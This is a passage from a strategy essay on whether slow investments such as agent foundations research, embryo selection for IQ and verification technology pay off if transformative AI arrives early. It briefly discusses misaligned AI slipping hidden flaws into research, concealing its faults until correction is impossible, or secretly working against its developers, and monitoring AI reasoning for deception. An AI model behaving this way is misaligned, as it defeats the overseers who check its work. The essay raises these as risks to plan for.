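Some AI research takes even longer to pay off than a new field or a treaty. Researchers in agent foundations, for example, try to describe mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Their results could help engineers build AI that reliably does what people want, but human researchers may need decades to reach them, so the work looks like a waste if transformative AI arrives in 2030.

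In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that it makes sense to work on agent foundations even in the years or months before AI takes over alignment research. He expects that AI systems will at some point be able to do this research, and that someone will have to tell them what to work on. They can continue a line of research more easily if people have already stated its problems clearly, even if the work is nowhere near practical use. Without such unfinished programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth studying. His argument does not depend on transformative AI being likely to arrive late.

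If Nesov is right, it is a mistake to count unfinished work on these investments as worthless. Suppose a programme needs 30 years of human work. At a 10% annual hazard rate, people have a 4% chance of finishing it before AI arrives, so it needs 24 times the payoff of work that helps at once. If the unfinished programme is still worth a tenth of its full payoff when AI arrives first, the required payoff falls from 24 times to about 7. At a 5% rate, it falls from 4.7 times to 3.4, so Nesov's argument makes the most difference when AI is likely to arrive early. The lower figures are somewhat optimistic, because a programme that is only a year old has produced little that AI could build on.

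The figure of a tenth comes from one of Nesov's critics, a commenter named Charbel-Raphaël, who estimated that early arrival makes long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory also takes away from testing current models or advising governments. He suspected, too, that the argument appeals to theorists because it lets them continue their existing work.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that someone has to choose to assign AI to the unfinished research. If the leaders of AI companies do not respect a research direction, their AI agents will probably never pursue it. Theorists who accept Nesov's argument should therefore explain publicly how their research would help, build good relations with the companies, and postpone work that needs a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy.

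John Wentworth thought company leaders would matter much less. He argued that as long as one leading company sells access to its best models, outside researchers can use them for any purpose, so they should practise directing AI. Lucas Teixeira doubted that this access would last, because he expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. Thane Ruthenis pointed out that companies might also stop selling their strongest models, for instance because criminals could use them for cyberattacks. If progress had become very fast by then, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with far weaker AI. A small group of theorists with no allies inside a company is therefore taking a considerable risk.

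Flawed early research could also do harm, because AI researchers might build on its mistakes. Charbel-Raphaël asked how anyone could be confident that today's agent foundations research is heading in the right direction. He suggested giving AI researchers less material of higher quality, perhaps about how to do research and check results. Another commenter thought the most useful things to hand over would be a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work.

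The experiments with automated researchers do not settle the dispute. Human ideas did not help Chen and colleagues' agents, but those ideas took hours rather than years to develop, and a program could score the results, which it cannot do for most foundational theory. AI models probably need people to choose a direction for now, because they are still bad at judging research proposals.

The argument also assumes that the AI doing the research is capable enough to finish it and still trustworthy. Some commenters rejected this outright. A misaligned AI could produce a theory with a hidden flaw, and people who hadn't studied the subject probably wouldn't notice. This is another reason to keep some human experts in these fields, even if AI does most of the work.

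However good AI is, it cannot finish some research quickly. One commenter gave the example of ageing, where scientists have to follow the same people for many years. AI researchers in 2035 could analyse the resulting records very quickly, but only if somebody had started collecting them long before.

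## Human intelligence enhancement

Human intelligence enhancement pays off more slowly than almost any other way of preparing for transformative AI, because children take two decades to grow up and AI cannot shorten that time. Its advocates accept the delay because they doubt that today's researchers can make superhuman AI safe, and they hope that much more capable people could.

### The case for abler researchers

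Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for enhancing human intelligence in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the problem of aligning AI with people's intentions probably has a solution. But researchers would have to get it right on the first critical try, which they think is far beyond anyone working today. People "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might notice their own blind spots and succeed. Even if they failed, they could help by designing better treaties and policies. They could also speed up medicine and science, which would weaken the argument for rushing to build superhuman AI.

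In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims for many people whose cognitive ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would be at that level, so probably nobody has ever reached it. It corresponds to an IQ of 205, far above anything a test can measure. He would stop there because going further adds risk without much need.

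The proposal assumes that a shortage of insight holds alignment back. Benson-Tilsen argues in his *FAQ* that money and other resources cannot make up for that shortage. Enhanced people will arrive too late to matter if AI agents like those of Chen and colleagues learn to do all of the alignment work reliably. But if nobody can trust AI with that work and ordinary researchers cannot do it, enhancement is one of the few options left.

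### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy a weak form of enhancement. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and a company calculates a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, without changing any DNA.

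The expected gain over an average embryo is the product of two numbers:

Expected gain = E(n) × s

E(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The term s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings.

Researchers have to estimate s by comparing siblings, because a score can predict differences between families for reasons unrelated to a child's own genes. For instance, educated parents give their children both genes and books, and a score may pick up the effect of the books. Siblings grow up with the same parents, so comparing their scores is a much fairer test.

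Herasight, an American company that sells embryo scores, ran such a test on 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank, a large British database of genetic and health records. It had kept these siblings out of the data it used to build the score. Each had taken a 13-question reasoning test that lasts a few minutes. The score explained 16.4% of the variation in their results, whereas earlier scores had explained at most 10%. Its correlation with the results was 0.406 when Herasight ignored family membership and nearly nine-tenths as large, 0.355, in the fairer comparison within families.

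A short test measures intelligence imprecisely, which makes the score look less accurate than it is. When people retake this test, their two results correlate at only 0.607, so Herasight divided 0.355 by the square root of 0.607 and got 0.456. The same method gave 0.408 for 736 pairs of American twins and siblings aged 9 and 10. The weighted average of the two estimates is 0.448.

The genetic variance among siblings is half that of the whole population, so the spread of their scores is about 71% (the square root of one half) of the population's. So s is 0.448 × 0.71 × 15, or about 4.75 IQ points. Multiplying by 1.54 gives an expected gain of 7.3 points from ten embryos.

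| Embryos | E(n) | Gain over an average embryo | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 points | 11.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 points | 14.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 points | 17.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 points | 23.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.4 points | 30.8 points |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten increases the gain by only about 60%. Many couples also get fewer than ten healthy embryos, and if the best one does not implant, they have to use their second choice.

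### Where 14.3 points comes from

Nucleus Genomics, a competitor of Herasight, advertises a number twice as large. In September 2026 it published an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the gap between the embryos with the highest and lowest scores. Nucleus puts the top embryo's advantage over an average one at about 7.2 points.

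The formula gives the same answer. If the gap among ten embryos is 14.3 points, then s is 4.65 and the gap among five is 10.8, which is the figure Nucleus gives. The two companies promise almost the same gain. A couple who chose at random would get an average embryo, so the relevant gain is about 7 points. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ gap*, mentions an outside analysis that puts the gain nearer 5. All of these figures are predictions based on people conceived without selection, and it will be years before anyone can test the selected children as adults.

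### What geneticists dispute

In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates that choosing among ten embryos could raise IQ by at most about 6 points. He starts from an estimate that common genetic variants explain 14% of the variation in IQ within families, and argues that no score built from those variants can do better. Herasight's result before its correction for the short test is equivalent to 12.6%, or 5.8 points, below Gusev's maximum. The difference between 6 and 7 points therefore comes largely from that correction. The correction seems reasonable for parents who care more about a child's lasting ability than the result of one short test, although it assumes that errors on the test are unrelated to genes.

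Gusev also points out that when people retake an IQ test after 30 days, their scores move up or down by an average of 8 points. A gain of 7 points would therefore be hard to notice in one child, but it could still be worthwhile, because random errors cancel out over a large group and leave the real gain visible.

Gusev's more serious criticism concerns a strange result in UK Biobank. Researchers compared how genetic variants affect their carriers' IQ with how the same variants in parents are associated with their children's IQ. The two sets of effects had a correlation of −0.59, so variants that seemed to help their carriers tended to go with lower IQ in the carriers' children. Biased sampling explains at most part of this. Gusev concludes that the data contain confounding that nobody understands and that could distort the scores. He does not think the genes really work in opposite directions.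 Herasight's sibling test answers much of this criticism, but researchers using another dataset recently found a larger drop in accuracy within families.

Variants that raise IQ might also cause harm. Herasight checked its score against 20 psychological traits in American children and found mostly favourable associations, such as fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, and no increase in autistic traits. But this check compared children from different families, so unlike the sibling test, it doesn't control for differences in family background.

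Outsiders cannot verify Herasight's accuracy figures because the company keeps its method secret. One scientist who reviewed the study before publication strongly recommended rejecting it unless the company disclosed the details. Herasight replied that the score is a commercial product and that a second score built from public data supports its main conclusions.

Nucleus has faced harsher criticism, some of it from its rival. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Herasight claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points when it launched its own test and called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares Nucleus with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, partly because intelligence has no major genetic markers. That argument alone is weak, since a score can combine thousands of minor markers.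 In September 2026, the advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately pick the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

Doctors' organisations oppose polygenic embryo screening for now. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that it is not ready for clinical use, even to reduce disease risk. Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), adds that nobody should use it to select nonmedical traits. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also says clinics should not offer the screening yet, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*.

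### From seven points to fifty

Even if the companies are right, seven IQ points would do little for AI safety. Suppose 10,000 couples of average ability each choose the best of ten embryos. Without selection, about 14 of their children would have an IQ above 145. Selection would raise that to about 47, but none of them would be beyond the present range of human ability.

Benson-Tilsen's target requires methods that raise the polygenic score much further. He calculates that if a score explains one-ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is one-third, so raising the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, on average. With a score as accurate as Herasight's, the average gain would be 67 points. Because some children would exceed these averages for other reasons, about 1 in 20,000 would reach his target of seven standard deviations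 at the lower accuracy, and about 1 in 400 at the higher.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. In a population of eight billion, the highest score is a little over six standard deviations above the mean, so no living person shows what happens at ten. Variants that each help slightly on their own may help less, or do harm, when a child has nearly all of them. IQ is also an imperfect measure of the ability to do original research, as Benson-Tilsen accepts.

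Four methods might produce such large changes, alone or in combination.

| Method | How it would work | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs and sperm from stem cells | A laboratory turns a parent's body cells into stem cells, then into many eggs or sperm, so that the couple has more embryos | A reliable way to make healthy human eggs and sperm |
| Repeated selection | Cells in a dish go through several rounds of genetic shuffling, and technicians keep the best after each round | A way to make human cells shuffle their genes and then keep growing |
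| Chromosome selection | Technicians build one cell from the parents' best chromosomes | Tools to identify, move and combine single chromosomes without damage |
| Multiplex editing | Technicians change many variants in the same cell | Safe editing at hundreds of places, and knowledge of which variants cause the effect |

Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight prioritizes making eggs and sperm from body cells, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Having more embryos to choose from would not be enough on its own, since even 1,000 would add only about 15 IQ points.

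Repeated selection does better because each round starts from the embryos selected in the previous one. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 population standard deviations. If every round raised it that much, a gain of ten standard deviations would take more than nine rounds. Later rounds would probably gain less, because selection uses up the useful differences between the parents' genes. Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates that, once the method exists, the process would take a few months and cost about $100,000.

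The gain from chromosome selection is easier to estimate. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, and the better of two random copies averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for that chromosome. If technicians could choose the better copy of each of the 22 non-sex chromosomes from each parent, the polygenic score would rise by about 3.7 standard deviations. At Herasight's accuracy, that is worth about 25 IQ points, so this method would also have to be combined with another to reach 50.

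Editing requires better knowledge of genes than selection does. A variant in a polygenic score is often only a marker that people tend to inherit together with the variant that affects the trait. Selection passes on both, but editing the marker alone would not change the trait.

According to Benson-Tilsen, the main bottleneck for all four methods is getting the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs, sperm and early embryos each need particular marks. A cell that has spent months in a dish may have the wrong ones, and an embryo made from it may not develop normally. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody is known to have done this in humans. Methods that borrow chromosomes from natural eggs and sperm might avoid part of the problem, because those chromosomes already have the right marks.

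### Law and demand in 2026

Parents in the United States can choose embryos for predicted intelligence, since no federal law forbids it. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* shows that Nucleus still offered such predictions in December 2026, despite objections from doctors and the advertising watchdog. But Congress has repeatedly used a clause in the FDA's budget to stop the agency from considering any trial in which doctors would implant an edited embryo. Britain does not let clinics edit embryos for implantation or select them for intelligence. China sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison in 2019, a year after he announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

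The public may be more open to enhancement than these rules suggest. In *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which 61% of participants were willing to screen embryos for nonmedical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. People may behave differently when the embryos are their own and the test costs about $6,000 on top of IVF.

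Benson-Tilsen expects the legal obstacles to shrink as the methods prove safe, because almost the same technology could protect children from disease. Many more parents want healthy children than want geniuses, and their money would pay for most of the development. He also thinks developers could test most of the biology in cells and animals without waiting for children to grow up. A cautious regulator would probably still want to follow the first children for some years before letting thousands of parents use a new method.

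### Why enhancing adults may not be faster

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on adult enhancement instead if he saw a way to do it sooner, and would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a project, he thinks adult methods would take decades to develop, mainly because nobody knows what to change. Researchers already know from living people's genetic data which variants are associated with high intelligence, but they have no comparable data on changes to adult brains. They would have to try one change after another, wait months or years for results, and measure them with tests that people get better at through practice.

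Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of the connections that children's brains have, and the developmental processes that could compensate for a change have mostly ended. The skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver a treatment to enough cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is that editing genes in adult brains could raise IQ by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points.

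One problem with brain implants is that engineers do not know how to write a program that would help a person think, so Benson-Tilsen prefers connecting brain areas to each other, or one person's brain to another's. He estimates that linking areas within one brain would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while present implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record. Each tenfold increase might take several years. He considers simulating a whole brain on a computer too dangerous, because even partial success could lead to superhuman AI.

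Benson-Tilsen's argument about speed is weaker than his argument about whether adult methods would work. If a strong reprogenetic method takes ten years to develop, its first children will turn 20 about 31 years from now. An adult method that took 20 years to develop would be ready 11 years sooner. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the adult method would have a 36% chance of being ready before it, while the children would have a 20% chance of turning 20 before it. At 10% a year, those chances fall to 12% and 4%. Assuming equal benefits, reprogenetics would have to be 1.8 times as likely to succeed as the adult method to make up for the delay at the lower rate, and about 3 times as likely at the higher. Benson-Tilsen would probably say that it is, since he sees a clear path to large gains for children and none for adults.

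### When the children would be ready

Nobody knows how long the stronger methods will take to develop. In a 2022 model, Benson-Tilsen considered 5, 10 and 15 years. The table assumes that work begins in January 2027, that the first children are born a year after a method is ready, and that they can start research at 20.

| Method ready | Age at the start of 2045 | Turn 20 | Chance AI has not arrived by then, 10% hazard rate | 5% rate | 2% rate |
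|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now (embryo selection) | 17 | 2048 | 11% | 34% | 65% |
| In 5 years | 12 | 2053 | 6% | 26% | 59% |
| In 10 years | 7 | 2058 | 4% | 20% | 53% |
| In 15 years | 2 | 2063 | 2% | 16% | 48% |

If transformative AI arrives in 2045, even children selected with today's weak method will still be at school. If a stronger method is ready in ten years, children born using it will be seven. A few prodigies might do useful research at 16, but not enough to change the result. Benson-Tilsen himself calls reprogenetics almost totally useless if AI comes within 15 years.

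His model allows another 20 years for research after the enhanced people turn 20, so a method ready in 2037 would lead to safe AI in about 2078.

The case for enhancement therefore depends on transformative AI arriving well after 2045, because progress stalls or governments hold it back for a very long time. A deliberate delay could account for most of enhancement's value. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments stop AI development at the start of 2030 and enforce the ban for 30 years. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year without a ban, the possibility of a ban raises the chance that children born in 2038 turn 20 before AI arrives from 4% to 18%. If the annual chance is 5%, it rises from 20% to 33%. But a ban that ended in 2060 would give these children only two years to work as adults, so governments would have to maintain it for nearly 50 years to allow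 time for the research in Benson-Tilsen's model.

Benson-Tilsen thinks a ban also needs enhancement, because he expects any pause to weaken eventually. If people make no progress on a lasting solution during the pause, they will face the same danger when it ends. He also hopes a credible plan for making people more capable would reduce demand for superhuman AI even before the enhanced children grow up, although he presumes the effect would be small.

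### Funding

Philanthropic funding for this work is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $2–4 million in 2026 through a round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment. Applications closed on 8 July. Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers who recommended grants, though he had no final say. He wanted projects that could lead to very large gains, including work on the epigenetics of reproduction, tools for handling chromosomes, and studies of ethics and regulation. He was open to work on adults if applicants could explain why it would succeed.

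Private investors have more money but different aims. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, has backed Nucleus. Companies like Nucleus can fund better polygenic scores because parents will buy them now, but they have less reason to fund cell biology that may take ten years to yield a product.

### Whether abler people would make AI safer

Enhanced people might work on making AI more powerful instead of making it safe. AI companies would pay them well, and someone who can solve alignment can probably also design a stronger AI. The advocates reply that alignment depends more on insight than AI development does, since developers can also make progress with more chips and data. They add that smarter people would understand the danger better and be more likely to avoid it.

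The strength of this objection depends on why AI has not arrived by the time the children are adults. If governments have banned its development, most enhanced people will have little opportunity to speed it up and could help maintain the ban. If AI has stalled because researchers lack some important idea, enhanced people may be well suited to finding it. Enhancement is therefore safer as part of a long pause than as a hedge against slow progress.

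The AI researcher Beren Millidge objects that the values of greatly enhanced people might diverge from everyone else's. This would create a powerful group with its own goals, which is the danger people hoped to avoid with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans start out much closer to one another than to any machine. They share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning, and some very able people are also very kind. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that a genetically enhanced child would still have a human brain and childhood.

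These replies suggest that enhanced people are unlikely to break completely with human values, but people with ordinary human values can still be dangerous. Some very able people have been cruel or hungry for power, and using polygenic scores to select for IQ does not select for kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares think people have a chance of telling who is really kind, but someone far cleverer than the judges would be better at fooling them. Benson-Tilsen admits that wisdom and sanity are probably harder to increase than intelligence. He wants enhancement to be available to many people so that some of them have these qualities by chance. Others would have the opposite qualities, though a large and varied group would be harder for any one person to dominate. Society would at least have 20 years to get to know the first children, far longer than it would have with a new AI model.

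### Access and consent

Rich parents will probably be able to buy enhancement long before poor ones can. D'Agostino (2026) observes in *Optimized Offspring* that some families already pay for a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Today's embryo selection offers at most a modest advantage, but an advantage of 50 IQ points could divide society more deeply than any existing privilege. Public funding could reduce the gap, as it has for other medical treatments. Benson-Tilsen's plan also depends on large numbers of children, so its supporters have a reason to want low prices.

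Money would not remove all of the inequality, because companies build polygenic scores mostly from the DNA of people with European ancestry. Herasight's score kept 66% of its effect in African American children and 59% in East Asian American children. If the same losses apply within families, a gain of 7.3 points would shrink to 4.8 and 4.3. Larger genetic databases from other populations could fix this, but collecting them would take years.

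Children cannot consent to any of these methods, whereas adults could decide for themselves whether to accept a brain implant. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this drawback and suggests that parents could also select for exceptional physical and mental health. Nobody consents to the genes they are born with, and a child chosen from several embryos could not have existed with different ones, so the objection is fairly weak against embryo selection. It is stronger against editing and repeated selection, because a mistake could injure a child in a way that no natural conception would have. Parents and governments might also expect the children to devote their lives to a problem they did not choose. A programme that respected the children would have to let them choose other careers, so its planners would have to assume that only some would become AI researchers.

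## Why plans for early arrival leave slow investments out

A plan for AI that arrives within a few years has little reason to include human intelligence enhancement, because children born in 2028 would be too young to help in 2030. It is less clear whether such a plan should leave out training, regulators and verification technology, because some of their benefits come within three to five years. Published plans treat these investments very differently, depending largely on whether the planners expect governments to act.

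### What published plans recommend

*What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is a clear example of a plan without slow investments. Hobbhahn thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company that would follow his advice but accept a delay of no more than three months. At a minimum, the company would have to stop anyone from stealing its models and make sure that the first AI able to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against its developers. Hobbhahn hoped that this AI would then do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year.

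Most of the plan concerns work inside the company, such as monitoring the AI's written reasoning and testing what it can do. Hobbhahn wanted basic research to continue but gave it lower priority, because two or three years might be too short to work out the fundamentals. He also assumed that governments would pass no major laws or treaties in time. The plan leaves out slow investments because he was asking what to do with little time, and he told readers he was less interested in what they would do with substantially more. He still warned that some security measures take a few years to develop and will be ready only if companies start early.

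A commenter pointed out that the plan depends on governments not intervening. A plan for the same arrival date could instead include showing officials what dangerous AI can do, preparing them for emergencies and developing verification methods.

Three later plans do call for government action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, would ban the development of AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the team's earlier scenario, so *AI 2040* may reach senior officials too. The third plan, IFP's report on automated AI R&D, was published a month after *AI 2040*.

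| Plan | When advanced AI would arrive | Slow investments included | How the plan would reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | 2027 | None | Companies protect their models and monitor the AI that does safety research |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Date unknown | Verification and international supervision | Governments ban all work that materially advances superintelligence |
| *AI 2040* | 2030, or 2040 after a delay | Verification and joint regulation by the US and China | AI systems work on alignment during ten slower years |
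| IFP | Full automation of AI R&D possibly by 2028 | Verification and government technical staff | Governments prepare to slow only the most dangerous research |

Plans for early arrival do not neglect slow investments in verification and institutions. Eight of IFP's 23 recommendations deal with verification, and three more with the government's ability to understand AI. IFP also required its proposals to be useful even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely, which favours measures that keep their value if transformative AI arrives late.

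The AI Futures Project likewise centres its plan on verification. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, puts the development time at one to two years in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Harack and colleagues thought that verifying rules on data-centre computing could take up to five years of serious effort. If Alexander is right, verification is barely a slow investment, and even a plan for 2028 could include it.

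Some government action needs no long preparation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from aggressive bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that this threat already exists because such projects are easy to sabotage. The strategy's other two aims are to keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups and to use AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

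None of IFP's recommendations is specifically about training safety researchers, although the research programmes it wants from DARPA and the National Science Foundation would probably train some specialists. Fellowships such as MATS and GovAI's already train hundreds of people a year, so the absence of training from a plan does not show that the field neglects it.

### Why a ten-year delay leaves out enhancement

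Enhancement is missing even from *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence by ten years. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, children born in 2028 will be only 12. Alexander gives several reasons for not planning a much longer delay. Treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A government might hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI, which would take somewhat more than a decade according to the project's model. Chips and algorithms would also improve until anyone could train such an AI on a few scattered computers.

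Under Plan S, a stricter alternative to the plan, governments might gain more than 25 years. Human enhancement could help on that schedule, so a reader in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario asked why Plan S left it out. One of its authors replied that Plan S was only a sketch and that enhancement seemed less important to him than to others. He said the world could also prepare by improving public debate or building reliable lie detectors, and that enhanced people might race to build superintelligence. He was reluctant to raise a subject that would anger many readers unless he thought it important.

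The reader had hoped to raise the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. The author answered that this would take at least 40 years, since most parents would accept the technology only after seeing the first children grow up. This is a good objection to enhancing nearly everyone, but a weaker one to Benson-Tilsen's plan, which needs many enhanced people, though far fewer than a majority.

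### Greenblatt's case for early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. In a 2026 reply to Ord's essay, he argued that most people should focus on early arrival. He gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI R&D within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The 50% figure implies an average chance of about 13% a year that full automation happens, if it hasn't already. If that rate held, a 20-year project would have a 6% chance of finishing before AI R&D was fully automated.

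Greenblatt also thinks a given effort achieves more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and people can plan better for a world that has changed less. He expects early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work do more good when the danger is greater.

The argument that preparation for early arrival is more neglected holds for work that people can do at any time. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, people now in school will have had 20 years or more to work on the problem. But only today's researchers and funders can start a 20-year project in 2027, so a slow project may have as few people working on it or funding it as any preparation for early arrival.

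Greater danger also helps Greenblatt's case only if people can reduce it. Benson-Tilsen argues in his *FAQ* that if AI is really five years away, few routes to safety remain unless alignment turns out to be easy. Both Greenblatt's reply and Benson-Tilsen's objection depend on how hard alignment is, which nobody has settled.

Greenblatt is most sympathetic to a different objection, that much of the work should perhaps aim to improve a future in which AI does not take over, and that such work may achieve more if AI arrives late. He doubts both claims but says he is very uncertain.

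### How well early work carries over

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late arrival often helps little if AI arrives early. Better ways to supervise AI systems would be valuable whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045. A school outreach programme, or a political career that starts on a town council, would achieve almost nothing by 2028.

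This difference is smaller for work tied to the design of today's AI. Hobbhahn gives high priority to keeping an AI's written reasoning readable, so that people and other programs can check it for signs of deception. He assumes future systems will have much the same design as current ones. Ord points out in his essay for Forethought that neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed nine years earlier. Another change of that size by 2035 could make monitoring written reasoning useless, although the people who did it would still have learned how to test AI systems.

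Preparing for early arrival can also harm later efforts. Ord warns that if years pass without dramatic change, the public may dismiss both concern about AI and the people who predicted the change. He advises against making statements that would look foolish if transformative AI arrives late, and against compromising one's values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. Greenblatt agrees that planners should consider such harms but thinks they are usually small.

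Some slow investments would be more useful than others if AI arrives early. A new verification programme or testing body could be of some use by the end of 2028, while an enhancement programme could not. Greenblatt's argument therefore supports putting verification and regulators ahead of enhancement, but it is a poor reason to drop all three.

### Work that can wait

Oscar Delaney's 2026 list of reasons for acting on early or late arrival includes the ability to change course. People who prepare for early arrival can make new plans if AI does not come by then, but those who prepare for late arrival cannot recover the lost years if it comes early. One reader of the list was most persuaded by a simple version of this argument, that preparations for early arrival have to happen now, while the others can wait with little loss.

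Suppose transformative AI will arrive at the start of either 2031 or 2050, with equal odds, and 500 people begin preparing in January 2027. If they all prepare for 2031, they can do 2,000 person-years of work before that date. If AI does not arrive then, they can do another 9,500 person-years of work before 2050. They could therefore do almost five times as much work on the late scenario as on the early one, even after ignoring it for the first four years.

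But work that needs serial time cannot be postponed. If AI arrives in 2050, a 20-year project that starts in January 2027 will be ready three years before then, but one that starts in January 2031 will be ready a year too late, however many workers are added. Delaney accepts this exception, and gives as examples movements that grow by having each member recruit others, and perhaps some international agreements.

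Waiting also works only if the arrival date becomes clearer soon enough. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only hasty and blunt measures will still be possible. Years without transformative AI provide evidence of later arrival, but it accumulates slowly. A forecaster who considers hazard rates of 10% and 2% a year equally likely starts with an estimate of 6%, which should fall only to 5.2% after five such years and to 4.4% after ten. A funder who waited for strong evidence of late arrival could lose half the time a 20-year project needs.

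Postponing slow work makes more sense when later knowledge would change it, as it would change a regulator's detailed standards.

### Leaving slow work to AI

Hobbhahn and the AI Futures Project both expect AI to do research that would take people decades. In *AI 2040*, governments keep AI at about the level of the best human experts from the mid-2030s and use it for alignment research. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thought ten years would probably be too short for human researchers alone to solve alignment. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years.

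If that happens, AI could also do much of the research and engineering that slow investments need, such as designing sensors and finding better ways to handle chromosomes. It would save less time on projects that spend most of their years on something other than research and engineering. Suppose AI shortens the development of a strong reprogenetic method from ten years to two. The first children would then turn 20 after 23 years instead of 31, so an 80% cut in research time would shorten the whole project by only about 26%.

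Institutions also depend on people. AI could prepare a regulator's legal case overnight, but the regulator would still have to wait for the judges. Rival governments could use AI to check the design of an inspection device, but each might doubt the other's AI and want to see how the device performed over several years. Better analysis would help, though it would not give them a shared record of keeping agreements.

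A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argued that a government agency cannot easily more than double in size in a year. He thought AI assistants would help but doubted that they would fix an agency's dysfunction. CAISI's $10 million from Congress would pay for about 22 employees. If that staff doubled every year, it would take about three years to reach the 184 employees that IFP recommends, which is soon enough if transformative AI arrives in 2031 but too late if it arrives in 2028.

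Kokotajlo partly accepts this objection. He expects society to change more slowly than the speed of AI thought suggests, because people would still think at their usual pace. But he still expects it to change much faster than today, because AI would advise them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), argue that some problems will arise before superintelligence can help, and that people must begin work on some solutions well in advance.

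People can hand slow work to AI only if AI becomes a good and trustworthy researcher some time before it becomes too dangerous. Hobbhahn's imaginary company would delay for at most three months. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too short even for alignment, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its faults until people could no longer correct them. *AI 2040* gains extra years through an agreement that both governments can verify, so its plan can rely on AI to do the research only if engineers have already built the verification technology.

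Another reader asked why ten years of expert-level AI would not also produce powerful brain implants or gene therapies. One of the plan's authors doubted that implants would raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations. A researcher who had earlier proposed editing adults' genes now called that proposal very overoptimistic, but thought that changing the genes of future children would quite likely work within a couple of decades. If AI can do centuries of alignment research in a few years, it should speed up some of this biology too, though the children would still need time to grow up.

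### Gaps that nobody chose

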